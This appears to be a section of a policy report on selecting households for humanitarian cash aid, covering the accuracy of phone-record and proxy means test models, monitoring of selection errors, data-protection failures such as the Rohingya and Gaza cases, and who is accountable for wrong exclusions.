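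Besides speed, the main argument for paying every household is that selection makes many mistakes. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites Kidd and Athias's review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44%. Some of that exclusion comes from small budgets, which a universal payment doesn't increase. In the Bangladesh simulation, dividing $5 million among 100,000 households would give each $50. Under the proxy means test, the average poor household would get about $119, but 48% of poor households would get nothing.

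Whether screening households is worth the cost depends largely on how many of them need aid. Suppose an agency has $80,000 for 1,000 households, and 800 of them need aid. If it pays every household $80, $64,000 reaches those in need. If it spends $4 per household on screening, it can pay 800 households $95 each. Even if 90% of the households it pays need aid, $68,400 reaches those in need, only 7% more, and 80 households in need get nothing. If only 200 households need aid, paying everyone gets $16,000 to them. If the agency instead screens and pays 200 households $380 each, and the screening identifies 52% of those in need, 104 of them receive about $39,500 in all.

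*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) used household surveys from 34 countries to estimate the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1% with payments based on each household's visible traits. Paying everyone in a country the same amount would cost about 75% more, and varying payments only by area would cost 45% more. But in some of the poorest countries, universal payments would cost little more than the best targeted ones. These estimates are for lasting poverty and may not apply after a sudden disaster, which can put most of a district in need even in a richer country.

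Universal payment also produces errors, because the agency still has to draw a boundary, and a family just outside it may have lost as much as one inside. Newcomers may arrive to claim the money, and the agency must decide whether they qualify. The payment may also become too small for its purpose. For example, $80 might buy food for a month but not repair a roof. Area selection did poorly in Cox's Bazar because poor and less poor families live side by side there. It should do better after a flood, since the damage depends more on where people live.

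The shortage has led WFP to help only the most vulnerable of those who are short of food in some countries, and to cut rations in others even for people in emergency or catastrophe conditions (WFP, 2026). According to a WFP presentation of the findings, scoring households supports fairer choices but raises costs. Whether scoring is worth the money depends on whether the agency wants to reach the most vulnerable people, including those in remote places, or the largest number of hungry people.

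### Choosing a method

Once an agency has decided on its aim, the table can help it choose a method. The table starts with the situations that leave the least time.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Days to act, and most people in the area need help | Pay everyone there | Whether the payment is still large enough, and who lives just outside the boundary |
| Days to act, and only some people need help | Use an existing list and add people known to be affected | How old the list is, and who has arrived since |
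| Weeks to act, no usable list, and a budget below about $15 per household screened | Phone records, if people can register by phone | Whether phone companies have already agreed, and how people without phones can apply |
| Months to act, and a budget above about $50 per household screened | Proxy means test | Whether recent consumption data exist to calibrate it |
| A budget between those two | A short scorecard, or a local test of both methods | The real cost of a home visit |
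| Settled communities whose own view of need matters to the programme | Community ranking | Whether newcomers and minorities take part |
| A camp or village where nearly everyone is equally poor | A smaller payment to everyone, or a lottery if the sum can't be divided | Whether a few families have needs that call for separate help |

The time limits apply to an agency that has prepared nothing in advance. Selecting households by phone records is quick only if the agency already has the data agreements and a trained model. In Cox's Bazar, about ten months passed between the household census and the first payments. In Togo, rural registration began about two months after the phone survey. An agency that expects floods every year can do this work in the dry season, as it would when setting up a trigger for early action.

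An agency with an incomplete list must choose between screening more families and paying more of those already on it. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the median cost of a scorecard interview at $13 after adjusting for local prices, and compares it with a payment of $100, or about the cost of eight interviews. If the list covers only the villages near the road, those interviews may find a family in far greater need than the next one on the list. Spending the money on another payment does more good when the list already covers nearly everyone.

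## How selection systems fail in use and how to detect it

Most recall figures for phone records and proxy means tests come from trials in which researchers trained and tested a method on the same fresh survey. Conditions are seldom as good in a running programme, where the survey gets old, some people never appear in the data, applicants learn which factors affect selection, and busy staff stop checking. A list of recipients looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so an agency has to look for the errors.

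### People missing from the data

In the 2018–19 Togolese survey that Aiken and colleagues used, about 15% of households had no phone. In the countryside, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned one, which matters because Novissi paid individuals. Households that gave interviewers no phone number, because they had none or refused, consumed $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for the others. In Cox's Bazar, only 4% of households had no phone, and Aiken and colleagues found that these households consumed slightly more than the rest ($6.49 a day compared with $6.15, adjusted for local prices).

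When a model can only find households that have phones, the harm depends on how many poor households lack them. Suppose the model finds half of the poor households with phones. If 25% of poor households have no phone, it finds only 37.5% of all poor households. If 4% have none, it finds 48%.

The model also could not score about 27% of Novissi registrations in late 2020, because they came from SIM cards that had made no calls and sent no texts in the previous months. Some people had probably bought a card just to register. Others shared a handset, which Novissi allowed as long as each person had their own SIM and voter card, and a family may have registered one member on its main card and the rest on spare ones. When several people share a single card, the model scores their combined calls as if one person had made them.

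More poor people missed out because they did not register than because the model rejected them. Roughly 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Among the poorest people who had a voter card and managed to register, the model selected 61%. If the poorest voters tried and succeeded as often as everyone else, then out of every 100, about 71 did not register, the model rejected about 11, and it selected about 18.

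Requiring a voter card also excluded people who cannot vote, which normally includes refugees. Refugees who have not registered with any agency are the hardest to find, because they are missing from the aid lists too. For years, Bangladesh barred Rohingya refugees from buying SIM cards, so many used cards in other people's names.

To estimate how many households a programme's database is missing, staff have to list every household in a few randomly chosen villages or camp blocks and check how many have registered and have a score. In Cox's Bazar, 6% of households had no score. An agency can reserve part of its budget for such households, at least in proportion to their share of the population, and select among them with a short scorecard or a lottery instead of ranking them last.

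### Models and lists that age

Aiken and colleagues also tested Novissi's selection using a model trained on the 2018–19 survey. Precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, or 10–14%. The up-to-date model was only 8 points more precise than choosing whole prefectures, so using the old survey would have removed most of that advantage. The researchers describe the old data as 18 months old in one passage and roughly two years old in another. The old survey was also national and face to face, while the new one reached poor rural cantons by phone, so the age of the data may not explain the whole drop. Old phone records are also incomplete, since 21% of the numbers surveyed in 2020 had not been on the network in 2019.

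*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how proxy means tests become less accurate with age, using repeated surveys of the same households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. In a programme for the poorest 30%, an up-to-date test had an exclusion error of 37%, which rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. The yearly rise ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda. Old household data increased error about three times as much as an old formula did, but it is also far more expensive to replace. In a typical country, revisiting every household on the list costs about $31 million, while a new sample survey to recalibrate the formula costs $1.3 million.

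The best interval between updates depends on how much money an inaccurate list misdirects. The amounts below are yearly benefits, adjusted for local prices and averaged over every household on the list, including those that receive nothing.

| Average benefit per listed household | Update both the formula and the household data |
|---|---|
| Under $80 | Every 6–10 years |
| $80–250 | Every 2–4 years |
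| Over $250 | Every 1–2 years |

GiveDirectly's payment in Cox's Bazar was worth $955 at local prices and went to 21% of households. If repeated yearly, it would average about $200 a year per listed household, which puts it in the middle row. Most of the 13 national programmes the researchers examined should update every one to three years, but such programmes typically wait five to eight.

*Moving targets*, a preliminary draft, also gives yearly losses of 9 points in its introduction and 6 in its results. Both figures refer to the share of variation in consumption that the test explains, and reading them as lost recall greatly exaggerates how quickly the test loses accuracy. If recall fell by 1.7 points a year, the proxy means test in Cox's Bazar would still have recall of about 49% after two years, well above that of phone records. Misreading the 9-point figure as lost recall would put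 it at 34%.

Other methods may lose accuracy more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites research from Burkina Faso in which community ranking was at first less accurate than a proxy means test but more accurate after one year. Residents had given weight to traits that better predicted future poverty.

An agency can detect when a selection model is becoming outdated by re-interviewing a few hundred people each year and comparing their answers with their scores. It should also choose models by how well they predict data from a later year. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* draws this lesson from a contest in which developers estimated poverty from incomplete surveys.

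### Why a shock can break the model

Regularly updating a proxy means test does little to help it identify households made poor by a flood last week, because the traits it measures change too slowly. World Bank research on estimating poverty from older surveys found that more sophisticated algorithms don't solve this problem, because they can't recover information missing from their inputs.

Phone records change after a shock, but not necessarily in the direction the model learned. A family that has lost its home may phone relatives across the country for help, and a model trained in normal times may rate the family as wealthier because of the extra calls and contacts. A transfer from a cousin abroad can have the same effect by raising the family's mobile money balance. A broken cell tower can make a whole district look poor. Novissi's model relied heavily on where people called from, so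 a family that fled from a poor prefecture to the capital could start to look better off. The size of these effects has not been measured, but they could all appear at once, in the weeks when the agency most needs the scores.

*Shooting a Moving Target* (2024) followed households in Colombia's social registry through the 2020 economic crisis. Updating the data behind the proxy means test did not improve social welfare. Relaxing the eligibility threshold did, because it left out fewer poor households, although it also let in more that were not poor. A method that added data on shocks also reduced exclusion.

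The case for regular updates still holds despite these results, because it concerns slow change over several years. After a sudden shock, an agency should first find out who was hit, using flood maps, displacement records or a few direct questions about lost homes and income. A sharp change in a district's average score is a warning to stop relying on the model there until interviewers have checked it.

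### Unequal errors between groups

Researchers audit a method for fairness by taking a survey that records both poverty and group membership, simulating the selection, and comparing the groups. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues used two measures. The first is the share of a group that the method selects minus the share that is truly poor. The second is the difference between each household's predicted and true rank, divided by the number of households. It shows whether the method consistently ranks a group too high or too low.

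The phone model showed only small differences by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. But the first measure can miss serious unfairness, as this invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 100 | 100 |
| Poor | 30 | 30 |
| Selected | 30 | 30 |
| Poor and selected | 21 | 9 |
| Exclusion error | 30% | 70% |

Both groups receive their share of payments, so the measure is zero for each. Yet a poor household in group B is more than twice as likely to be left out as one in group A. An audit should therefore always compare the groups' exclusion errors as well.

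The Togolese audit covered 4,171 household heads whose phone numbers matched the companies' records, so it could show little about wives in households headed by men and nothing about people without phones. The researchers used the national survey because the 2020 phone survey had not recorded all the traits needed for the audit, so they never audited the model that chose Novissi's rural recipients.

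Evaluators need to oversample small groups to measure their error rates precisely. In a random survey of 5,000 households, a minority that makes up 5% of the population and has a poverty rate of 21% would contribute only about 53 poor households. The estimate of its exclusion error would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Researchers in Cox's Bazar sorted neighbourhoods by their share of minority households before drawing the sample. They found that phone records and community ranking were both slightly less accurate for minorities.

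If an audit finds a gap, the agency should first look for its cause. More interviews with the affected group may fix a model that had too few examples to learn from, but they won't help people without phones.

### What happens when people learn the rule

Once people know that owning a motorbike counts against them, some will hide theirs at a relative's house. Officials can cheat too, and on a larger scale. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) showed that after Colombian municipalities learned the formula behind the national poverty score, a suspicious number of scores appeared just below the cut-off.

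To qualify for aid, people seem to lie about what they own more often than they change what they own. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested this in Indonesia, where the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. Households in those provinces reported fewer televisions six months later, but television sales and actual SIM ownership did not change.

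In Cox's Bazar, households' ratings of their own economic position matched consumption better than the community's ranking did (a rank correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.15). No aid depended on those answers, however, and Aiken and colleagues doubt that a programme could use them to award money. A rule that pays the people who spend least on calls would also be easy to exploit, because people can move their calls to a second SIM. A model with a thousand features is harder to manipulate but also harder to explain.

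The clearest sign of gaming is a cluster of scores just inside the cut-off. If about 500 households fall in each one-point band, but 900 fall just inside the limit and 150 just outside it, someone has probably adjusted the forms. Unannounced visits to a random sample of those 900 would show whether this happened. Agencies can also hide the scores from the staff who fill in the forms. Keeping the whole formula secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

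### Crude criteria in Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's National Aid Fund launched Takaful, a national welfare programme now called the Unified Cash Transfer, in 2019 with World Bank support. The fund first rejects households that don't meet basic conditions. It then ranks the rest by 57 indicators, using the application form and records from 37 government agencies. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

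Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) criticised several of the criteria after 70 interviews, 36 of them with applicants.

- **Cars.** A car less than five years old disqualifies a family, and an older one lowers its chances. Mariam, who lives in one of Jordan's poorest villages, uses the family car to fetch water and can't always afford the diesel. The programme dropped her family in 2022.
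- **Electricity and water.** Higher use counts as a sign of wealth, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. Most of those asked used 500–600 kWh a month, well above the median of 300.
- **Household size.** Only Jordanian members count. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children therefore counts as a family of one, because she can't pass on her citizenship.
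- **Declared expenses.** Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop, earns 250 dinars a month and has expenses of 460. He had to report lower expenses before he could submit the form.

The fund replied that applicants may report expenses about 20% above their income, which would let Abdelhameed report roughly 300 dinars. It had introduced the limit because many applicants declared high expenses and no income. It also said that no single indicator excludes a family, except a newer car or a business worth 3,000 dinars or more. It refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. The bank said it was helping to refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023.

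Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost just under 1% of GDP in the first year and slightly over 2% by 2035.

The interviews show how the criteria go wrong but not how often. Electricity use may well predict consumption on average but still mislead when a family is heating a cold flat. Every proxy has such exceptions, and a weighted score can partly offset them with other traits. Automatic exclusions are harder to defend because a newer car disqualifies a family regardless of its other circumstances. The rule on household size leaves out people who share the household's meals, which isn't a statistical error.

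The programme has grown since then. Zawya's *Jordan* reports that it supported 198,868 households in 2025 and that the fund surveyed 36,866. World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) describes the programme as recognised best practice. The World Bank (2025) also describes a follow-on programme that is meant to use an "upgraded national welfare formula" to give 150,000 people health insurance. According to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*, the launch of a new social registry was delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026. In *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (2025), Janz and Nimeh found that the payments improved school enrolment and employment among household heads but had little effect on income or possessions.

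The fund could survey poor households, paid and unpaid, to find out how many the formula misses, which it can't learn from the number of households paid or the effect on them. It could then compare the traits of the two groups. If the formula leaves out 80% of poor families with an old car but only 50% of those without one, it gives too much weight to owning a car.

### Staff who defer to a score or ignore it

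The World Bank's *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* presents it as an advantage that the platform "eliminates human decision in the calculation of the eligibility score". Removing human decisions makes it harder for an official to favour a relative, but also removes a chance to notice that a record is wrong. Many agencies instead let staff review the scores, and the evidence on how well that works is mixed.

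When Poland's job centres began scoring unemployed people in 2014, clerks changed fewer than one result in 100. But De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania showed better judgement. They were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong than correct ones. These staff could draw on the details of each call, whereas a relief worker with 300 names to approve by evening has much less information.

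The share of scores that staff overrule is only a first clue to whether their review works. A rate near zero may mean that the model is good or that staff approve its scores without checking them. An agency can find out by mixing 20 invented files with plainly wrong scores into the normal workload and counting how many staff approve. Having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the score also helps. If staff overrule half the list, the agency should survey some of those households to learn whether the changes were improvements or favours.

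### A monitoring plan

The main way to detect selection errors is to survey a random sample of households, both selected and rejected. Complaints can't replace the survey, because people who never heard of the programme don't complain. Interviewers should measure consumption before the first payment, since the cash makes recipients look less poor.

To estimate an exclusion error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an agency needs

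n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.05²

poor households, where p is the expected error. The number is largest at p = 0.5, which gives 385. Nobody knows in advance which households are poor, so if 21% are, the agency has to interview about 1,830 households to find 385 poor ones.

Sampling the selected and rejected lists separately is cheaper. In a programme the size of the simulated one in Cox's Bazar, with 21,000 households selected and 79,000 rejected, interviews with 400 selected and 900 rejected households would give the required precision. Suppose 128 of the selected households interviewed (32%) and 162 of the rejected ones (18%) are poor. Applied to the full lists, these rates imply that the programme selected 6,720 poor households and missed 14,220, an exclusion error of 68%, give or take about four points.

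Neighbours tend to be alike, so a survey that visits a few households in each village may need 50% more interviews, or 1,950 in total. Interviews cost about $9 each in Cox's Bazar. At that price, 1,950 would cost about $18,000, less than 0.4% of a $5 million budget. National consumption surveys elsewhere have cost $50 to $500 per household, so a small programme may have to accept a wider margin of error or use a shorter questionnaire.

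The agency should decide before the survey which result would make it stop using the method. A sensible limit depends on the method it would use instead. In rural Togo, the exclusion error was 53% for the phone model and 61% for choosing whole prefectures. If an agency sets the limit at the midpoint, 57%, and its survey has a five-point margin of error, it has about a 6% chance of dropping a model whose error is still 53%, and the same chance of keeping one whose error has risen to 61%. The other limits in this table are examples to adapt.

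| Check | When | Pause new selections if |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a score | Every week of registration | They exceed 10% |
| Scores around the cut-off | After each registration round | Far more fall just inside than just outside |
| Invented files with wrong scores | Every three months | Staff approve more than four in 20 |
| Exclusion error | Every year and after any major shock | It exceeds 57% |
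| Exclusion error by group | With each survey | Two groups differ by over ten points, and chance is an unlikely explanation |

A pause should apply to new selections only. Families who already receive aid should keep it while staff investigate, because a sudden cut can do more harm than a few more months of inclusion errors.

The agency also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same data. If a phone company withdraws its records or the model fails its survey check, staff could use a ten-question scorecard, or pay everyone in the worst-hit areas a smaller amount. They should prepare the forms, budget and list of areas beforehand and test the fallback in a few villages, so they can switch within days.

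## Data protection and accountability to the people affected

An agency can learn from a survey that it leaves out half of the poor, but each family left out still needs a way to get its own case changed. People who depend on aid can seldom refuse to register, see what an agency has recorded about them or contest its decision. The records can also put them in danger, because a militia could use the same names, phone numbers and shelter locations that a distribution team uses to deliver food.

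### Rohingya refugees and the lists sent to Myanmar

In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began to jointly register Rohingya refugees who had fled atrocities in Myanmar. The refugees needed the resulting "Smart Card" to get food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also used the names, photographs and thumbprints from the registration to ask Myanmar which refugees it would take back. By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had accepted about 42,000, or 5%.

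Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees. All but one said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Staff asked the other man whether his data could be shared, but he thought he would lose his aid card if he refused. Refugees got a receipt, in English only, with a box showing whether Myanmar could receive their data. One of the three interviewees who could read English found "yes" ticked, although nobody had asked him. Myanmar cleared 21 of the 24 for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. At the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back.

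UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had separately asked every refugee whether it could share their data with Myanmar, and that those who refused still got the card. It also said that sharing the data protected refugees' right to return, since most had no papers proving where they came from. It conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases, but said its monitoring had found no harm.

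Human Rights Watch did not interview a random sample of refugees, so the interviews can't show how often staff skipped the question. But UNHCR acknowledges that it never carried out a "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment, which its own policy requires before such a transfer. It also said that the vast majority of refugees had agreed, without saying how many refused. Refugees were protesting against the registration in November 2018, partly because they feared forced return, so if almost nobody refused, many people probably did not understand the question or did not feel free to say no. An agency that asks for consent should count the refusals and treat a rate near zero as a warning.

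### The dispute over biometric registration in Yemen

In December 2018, WFP discovered that food was being systematically diverted by a local partner with links to the Houthi authorities, who control Yemen's capital, Sana'a. WFP then pushed for a biometric register, which identifies people by their iris, fingerprints or face. In early April 2019, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people after realising that the system bypassed their supervision, according to sources quoted in *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019). The Houthis wanted a Sana'a-based welfare agency to run the register. They argued that WFP's control of the data broke Yemeni law, and pointed out that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the coalition fighting them.

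In June WFP suspended food aid in Sana'a city, which affected 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers, according to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*. WFP and the Houthi authorities later reached an agreement, but eight months after the suspension the biometric system was still not running in Houthi areas, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*.

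Both sides had a real concern. Officials who run a register can fill it with invented names and sell the food. But if WFP ran the register, it would hold the population's fingerprints while receiving money from the other side in the war, and people cannot change their fingerprints after a leak.

One partial solution, from the ICRC's biometrics policy, is to store the fingerprint only on a card that the recipient keeps. A scanner can then confirm that the card belongs to the person holding it, without a central database. But the agency then can't tell when one person has registered twice under different names.

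A register may also still exist after the agreement that protected it has ended. *Yemen* (Hallam, 2026) reports that security forces raided WFP's offices in northern Yemen on 31 August 2025, and that the agency was closing its operations there in January 2026. On 29 January, Houthi authorities entered at least six unstaffed UN offices in Sana'a and took most of the telecommunications equipment, according to UN Yemen (2026). The UN did not mention any loss of recipients' data. An agency working in such a place should still assume that whoever controls the city may take its computers, and should plan how to lock or delete the records on them.

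### Breaches at the Red Cross and in Gaza

In January 2022 the ICRC found that hackers had reached the records of people in the Red Cross network's programme for reuniting separated families. Computer Weekly put the number of people affected at about 515,000. Most of the hackers' files were built to get past the ICRC's anti-malware software. The ICRC detected the intrusion within 70 days, after installing better detection tools. It shut the systems down, which interrupted the search for missing relatives, and publicly appealed to the hackers not to share, sell or leak the data.

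The Gaza breach of 14 May 2026 affected more people. Intruders got into the app that displaced Palestinians use to register for WFP's food and cash, and exposed the data of about 600,000 households. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and neighbourhoods. More than two million people, nearly everyone in Gaza, had registered.

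WFP says it acted immediately to shut down the platform and contain the intrusion. But it did not tell the people affected until 31 May, 17 days later, through the messaging app Telegram. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a joint statement by civil society groups, cites a report by The New Humanitarian that an outside expert had warned WFP of weaknesses two days before the breach. WFP said it knew of no misuse of the data, but an armed force that used the list to find someone would have no reason to announce it.

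WFP's own auditors had already raised related problems. Their 2023 audit of data protection included observations on privacy impact assessments and on information security at partner organisations. WFP (2024) found gaps in the controls on registration and data processing in Niger.

The app also asked for dates of birth, marital status, pregnancies, disabilities and the number of times a family had been displaced. WFP says such details help it give priority to the most vulnerable, including households headed by women. They are less useful when most people receive aid anyway, and WFP reaches about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month. Storing an answer that doesn't affect who gets food, or how much, only adds to the harm from a leak. An agency can test each question by running the selection without the answers to it and counting how many decisions change.

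### Palantir and the cost of leaving a supplier

Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose customers include US military, intelligence and immigration agencies. WFP began working with it in a 2017 pilot and in 2019 announced a five-year, $45 million partnership, reportedly free of charge. According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*, WFP said the pilot had already saved $30 million and that Palantir would not see data linked to individuals. In Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), critics warned that the deal could damage WFP's reputation and undermine the rights of the people it serves.

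WFP's logistics now depend heavily on DOTS, a platform built on Palantir's software. WFP credits companies such as Palantir with saving it enough money to feed another two million people for a year. But in August 2025 its internal auditors found that it had not adequately addressed key privacy concerns and had no "clearly defined exit strategy", according to *Drop Palantir* (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2026), an open letter that cites the leaked audit. The letter says WFP renewed the contract for five years in July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP in August as still preparing to renew it.

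The two sides also disagree about what data the platform holds. Jean-Martin Bauer, who heads WFP's food security analysis, said that no personal information about recipients passes through Palantir's software. The campaign group Tech for Bad found that WFP lists DOTS among the applications it uses for "data reconciliation" with SCOPE, its database of recipients. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipients' data as aggregated.

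All three statements could be true. Staff don't need names to compare 4,000 rations sent to a site with 3,900 families served there. But such totals are sensitive too, because a delivery plan for 4,000 families at one crossroads on Thursday shows where a crowd will gather. The Global Digital Justice Forum acknowledges no proof of misuse exists. An independent inspection of the data flows could settle the factual dispute, but WFP has not published the contract.

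The missing exit strategy is a problem even if Palantir has behaved perfectly. An agency that depends on a supplier's platform to run its supply chain has little power to refuse new terms. Before signing, it should secure the right to export all its data in an open format and forbid the supplier to reuse the data. A 2020 legal audit reportedly flagged wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". The agency should also run one country office without the platform for a week each year. A small NGO that rents a language model or buys phone-based scores needs the same precautions.

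### When consent is not a free choice

Consent means little when refusing it could mean going hungry. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* accepts this and lets agencies rely on other grounds, such as protecting a person's life. An agency that does so must show that it needs each piece of data, explain how it uses the data and consider objections. This is more demanding than having people tick a consent box, because the agency can no longer argue that the family agreed.

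Consent is still appropriate for uses that the aid doesn't depend on, such as research or sharing data with a government. The agency should ask about each use separately, in a language the recipient speaks, and make sure whoever hands out the card can't see the answer. Anyone who refuses should receive the same aid in another way.

### Keeping phone records with the phone companies

The phone-targeting study in Cox's Bazar avoided the most obvious danger, an aid agency holding a copy of everyone's call history. After households consented, the phone companies calculated the model's features on their own systems and released no raw records. The researchers could see, for example, how many contacts a person had but not who those contacts were. In Togo, by contrast, the model scored every active subscriber, including people who never applied for aid.

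Some risk remains. Features can identify a person even without a name. Seventeen independent yes-or-no facts can distinguish up to 131,072 people (2¹⁷), more than the 106,000 households listed in Cox's Bazar, and each person's row holds far more information than that. Someone who knows a few of a person's habits could find that person's row. The final list is also sensitive because it gives the phone numbers of thousands of poor people who are about to receive money. The companies still hold the raw records, which a government can demand whether or not an aid programme exists.

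The agency could ask the companies to run the model as well and return only a score. It would then hold less data, but the companies would learn who is poor, and the agency could not check the features for mistakes. A better compromise is probably for the agency to keep the features only for the people it surveys and delete everyone else's once the appeal period ends.

Families were also less free to refuse consent than the protocol suggests. The model ranked households without usable phone records last, so a family that refused to share its records would have had almost no chance of payment. Assessing such families with a short scorecard instead would fix this.

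### Who answers for a wrong exclusion

Suppose a phone company miscalculates one input to a supplier's model for a whole district, the model ranks families there as low priority, and an agency leaves 300 of them out of its aid programme. The families know only the agency, although the phone company and the supplier also contributed to the mistake.

| Organisation | What it controls | Who can hold it to account |
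|---|---|---|
| Relief agency | The aim, the method, the cut-off and appeals | Its board and donors; courts too, if it is an NGO |
| Host government | Official registers and permission to work | Its own courts, which refugees can seldom use |
| Donor | The budget and its conditions | Its parliament and auditors, but not recipients |
| Software supplier | The code and often the hosting | The agency, through the contract |
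| Phone company | The records and the features | The national regulator and the agency, through the contract |

The agency should answer to the family in every case, because it chose the method and can correct the decision. It can then recover its costs from a supplier or phone company if the contract allows. Mandefro found that the sector has no such rule. Without one, each organisation can blame another.

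If the agency belongs to the UN, the family can't take it to court. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. This immunity is meant to stop a host government from using its courts to control or punish the organisation, which is a danger in a place like Sana'a. In return, the convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private claims, but the UN itself decides which claims qualify, and a family that wrongly lost its rations is unlikely to succeed. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an outbreak that killed around 10,000 people, the organisation refused to consider the victims' claims, and a US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

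Immunity also stops a data protection authority from fining WFP over the Gaza breach. Access Now wants regulators and legal authorities to investigate, but those bodies would need WFP's cooperation. The ICRC has similar immunity in many countries under agreements with their governments. NGOs generally have no immunity, so a family may have more legal rights against a small charity than against the UN agency that hired it.

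Donors have more influence over agencies because they can attach conditions to their money. Access Now asks them to require independent security audits, and Human Rights Watch wants independently supervised impact assessments before agencies collect sensitive data. But the agency then answers to a government abroad, whose priorities may differ from those of the people on the list.

### Which rules bind

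Most of the rules written specifically for humanitarian data and AI are voluntary or internal. The binding rules are general laws, which mostly do not cover the largest agencies.

| Rule | Main demands | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis, an impact assessment for high-risk uses, notice of a breach to the regulator within 72 hours where possible | NGOs and companies established in the EU, even when they work elsewhere; UN bodies rely on their immunity |
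| EU AI Act | Human oversight, records and explanations for high-risk systems | Mainly suppliers and users in the EU |
| National data protection laws | Vary; Kenya, Nigeria and Togo all have one | NGOs, companies and usually the state itself |
| Data policies of UNHCR and WFP | Impact assessments and limits on sharing | Their own staff, with no route to a court |
| ICRC policy on AI | A humanitarian purpose and human responsibility for decisions | The ICRC |
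| UN-led guidance on data responsibility | Impact assessments, sharing agreements and plans for incidents | Nobody in law |
| SAFE AI framework | A readiness checklist and a transparency card | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

The GDPR protects people most strongly when nobody reviews the score they are given. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, the organisation must usually let the person ask for a person to step in, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR covers a German NGO selecting households in Chad, but a family there would struggle to use these rights without a lawyer or an address in Germany.

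The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. A system that a Greek ministry used to score asylum seekers for support would fit this description. One that an NGO used to allocate private donations in Chad probably would not, nor would a river forecast, which does not involve assessing individuals. People affected by a high-risk system gain a right to an explanation of its role in the decision. The duties for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has been moving to postpone them to December 2027.

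SAFE AI could matter more than its legal status suggests, because if a donor made the transparency card a condition of funding, it would bind any agency that accepted the grant. The card would still need evidence to support its claims. A statement such as "we monitor for bias" is worth little without the exclusion error for each group.

### A minimum procedure

An agency doesn't have to wait for a law to give people a fair process. These steps would cover most programmes that score households.

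1. Before launch, show the plan to people who may be affected, including some without phones or papers, and record what changed as a result. UNHCR's Jetson team learned this way that goat sales can precede flight.
2. Publish whom the programme is for, which data and traits count, and how many households it can pay. Use local languages, and radio or notices as well as text messages.
3. Tell everyone who is refused why, in their own language, and show them the facts on record so that they can correct them.
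4. Let a named person reverse the decision within 14 days, and set aside money for those who succeed.
5. Publish the exclusion error, overall and by group, with the number of appeals and the share upheld.

The third step is hard with a model based on phone data. With a proxy means test, staff can show a family that its record lists a car it sold last year. A model that adds up hundreds of decision trees provides no such reason, and staff should not invent one. They can explain that the model estimated the family's poverty from its phone use, that it misses many poor families, and that an interviewer can assess the family another way. An AI model can translate this message if a speaker of the language checks the translation, as Signpost's moderators check replies.

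Most of these steps don't have to delay the first payment, although the usual objection is that they take time in an emergency. The agency can write the criteria and explanations in the dry season and start hearing appeals after the money goes out. If it has only three days, it will probably pay everyone in the affected area, leaving few individual refusals to explain. Consultation and the impact assessment take weeks, so the agency should do them while preparing for a trigger.

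Access Now wants WFP to keep the Gaza app offline until a full risk assessment is complete, and also insists that safeguards must not delay aid. WFP can meet both demands only if people can register without the app. Paper registration is therefore part of data protection, as well as a service for people without phones.

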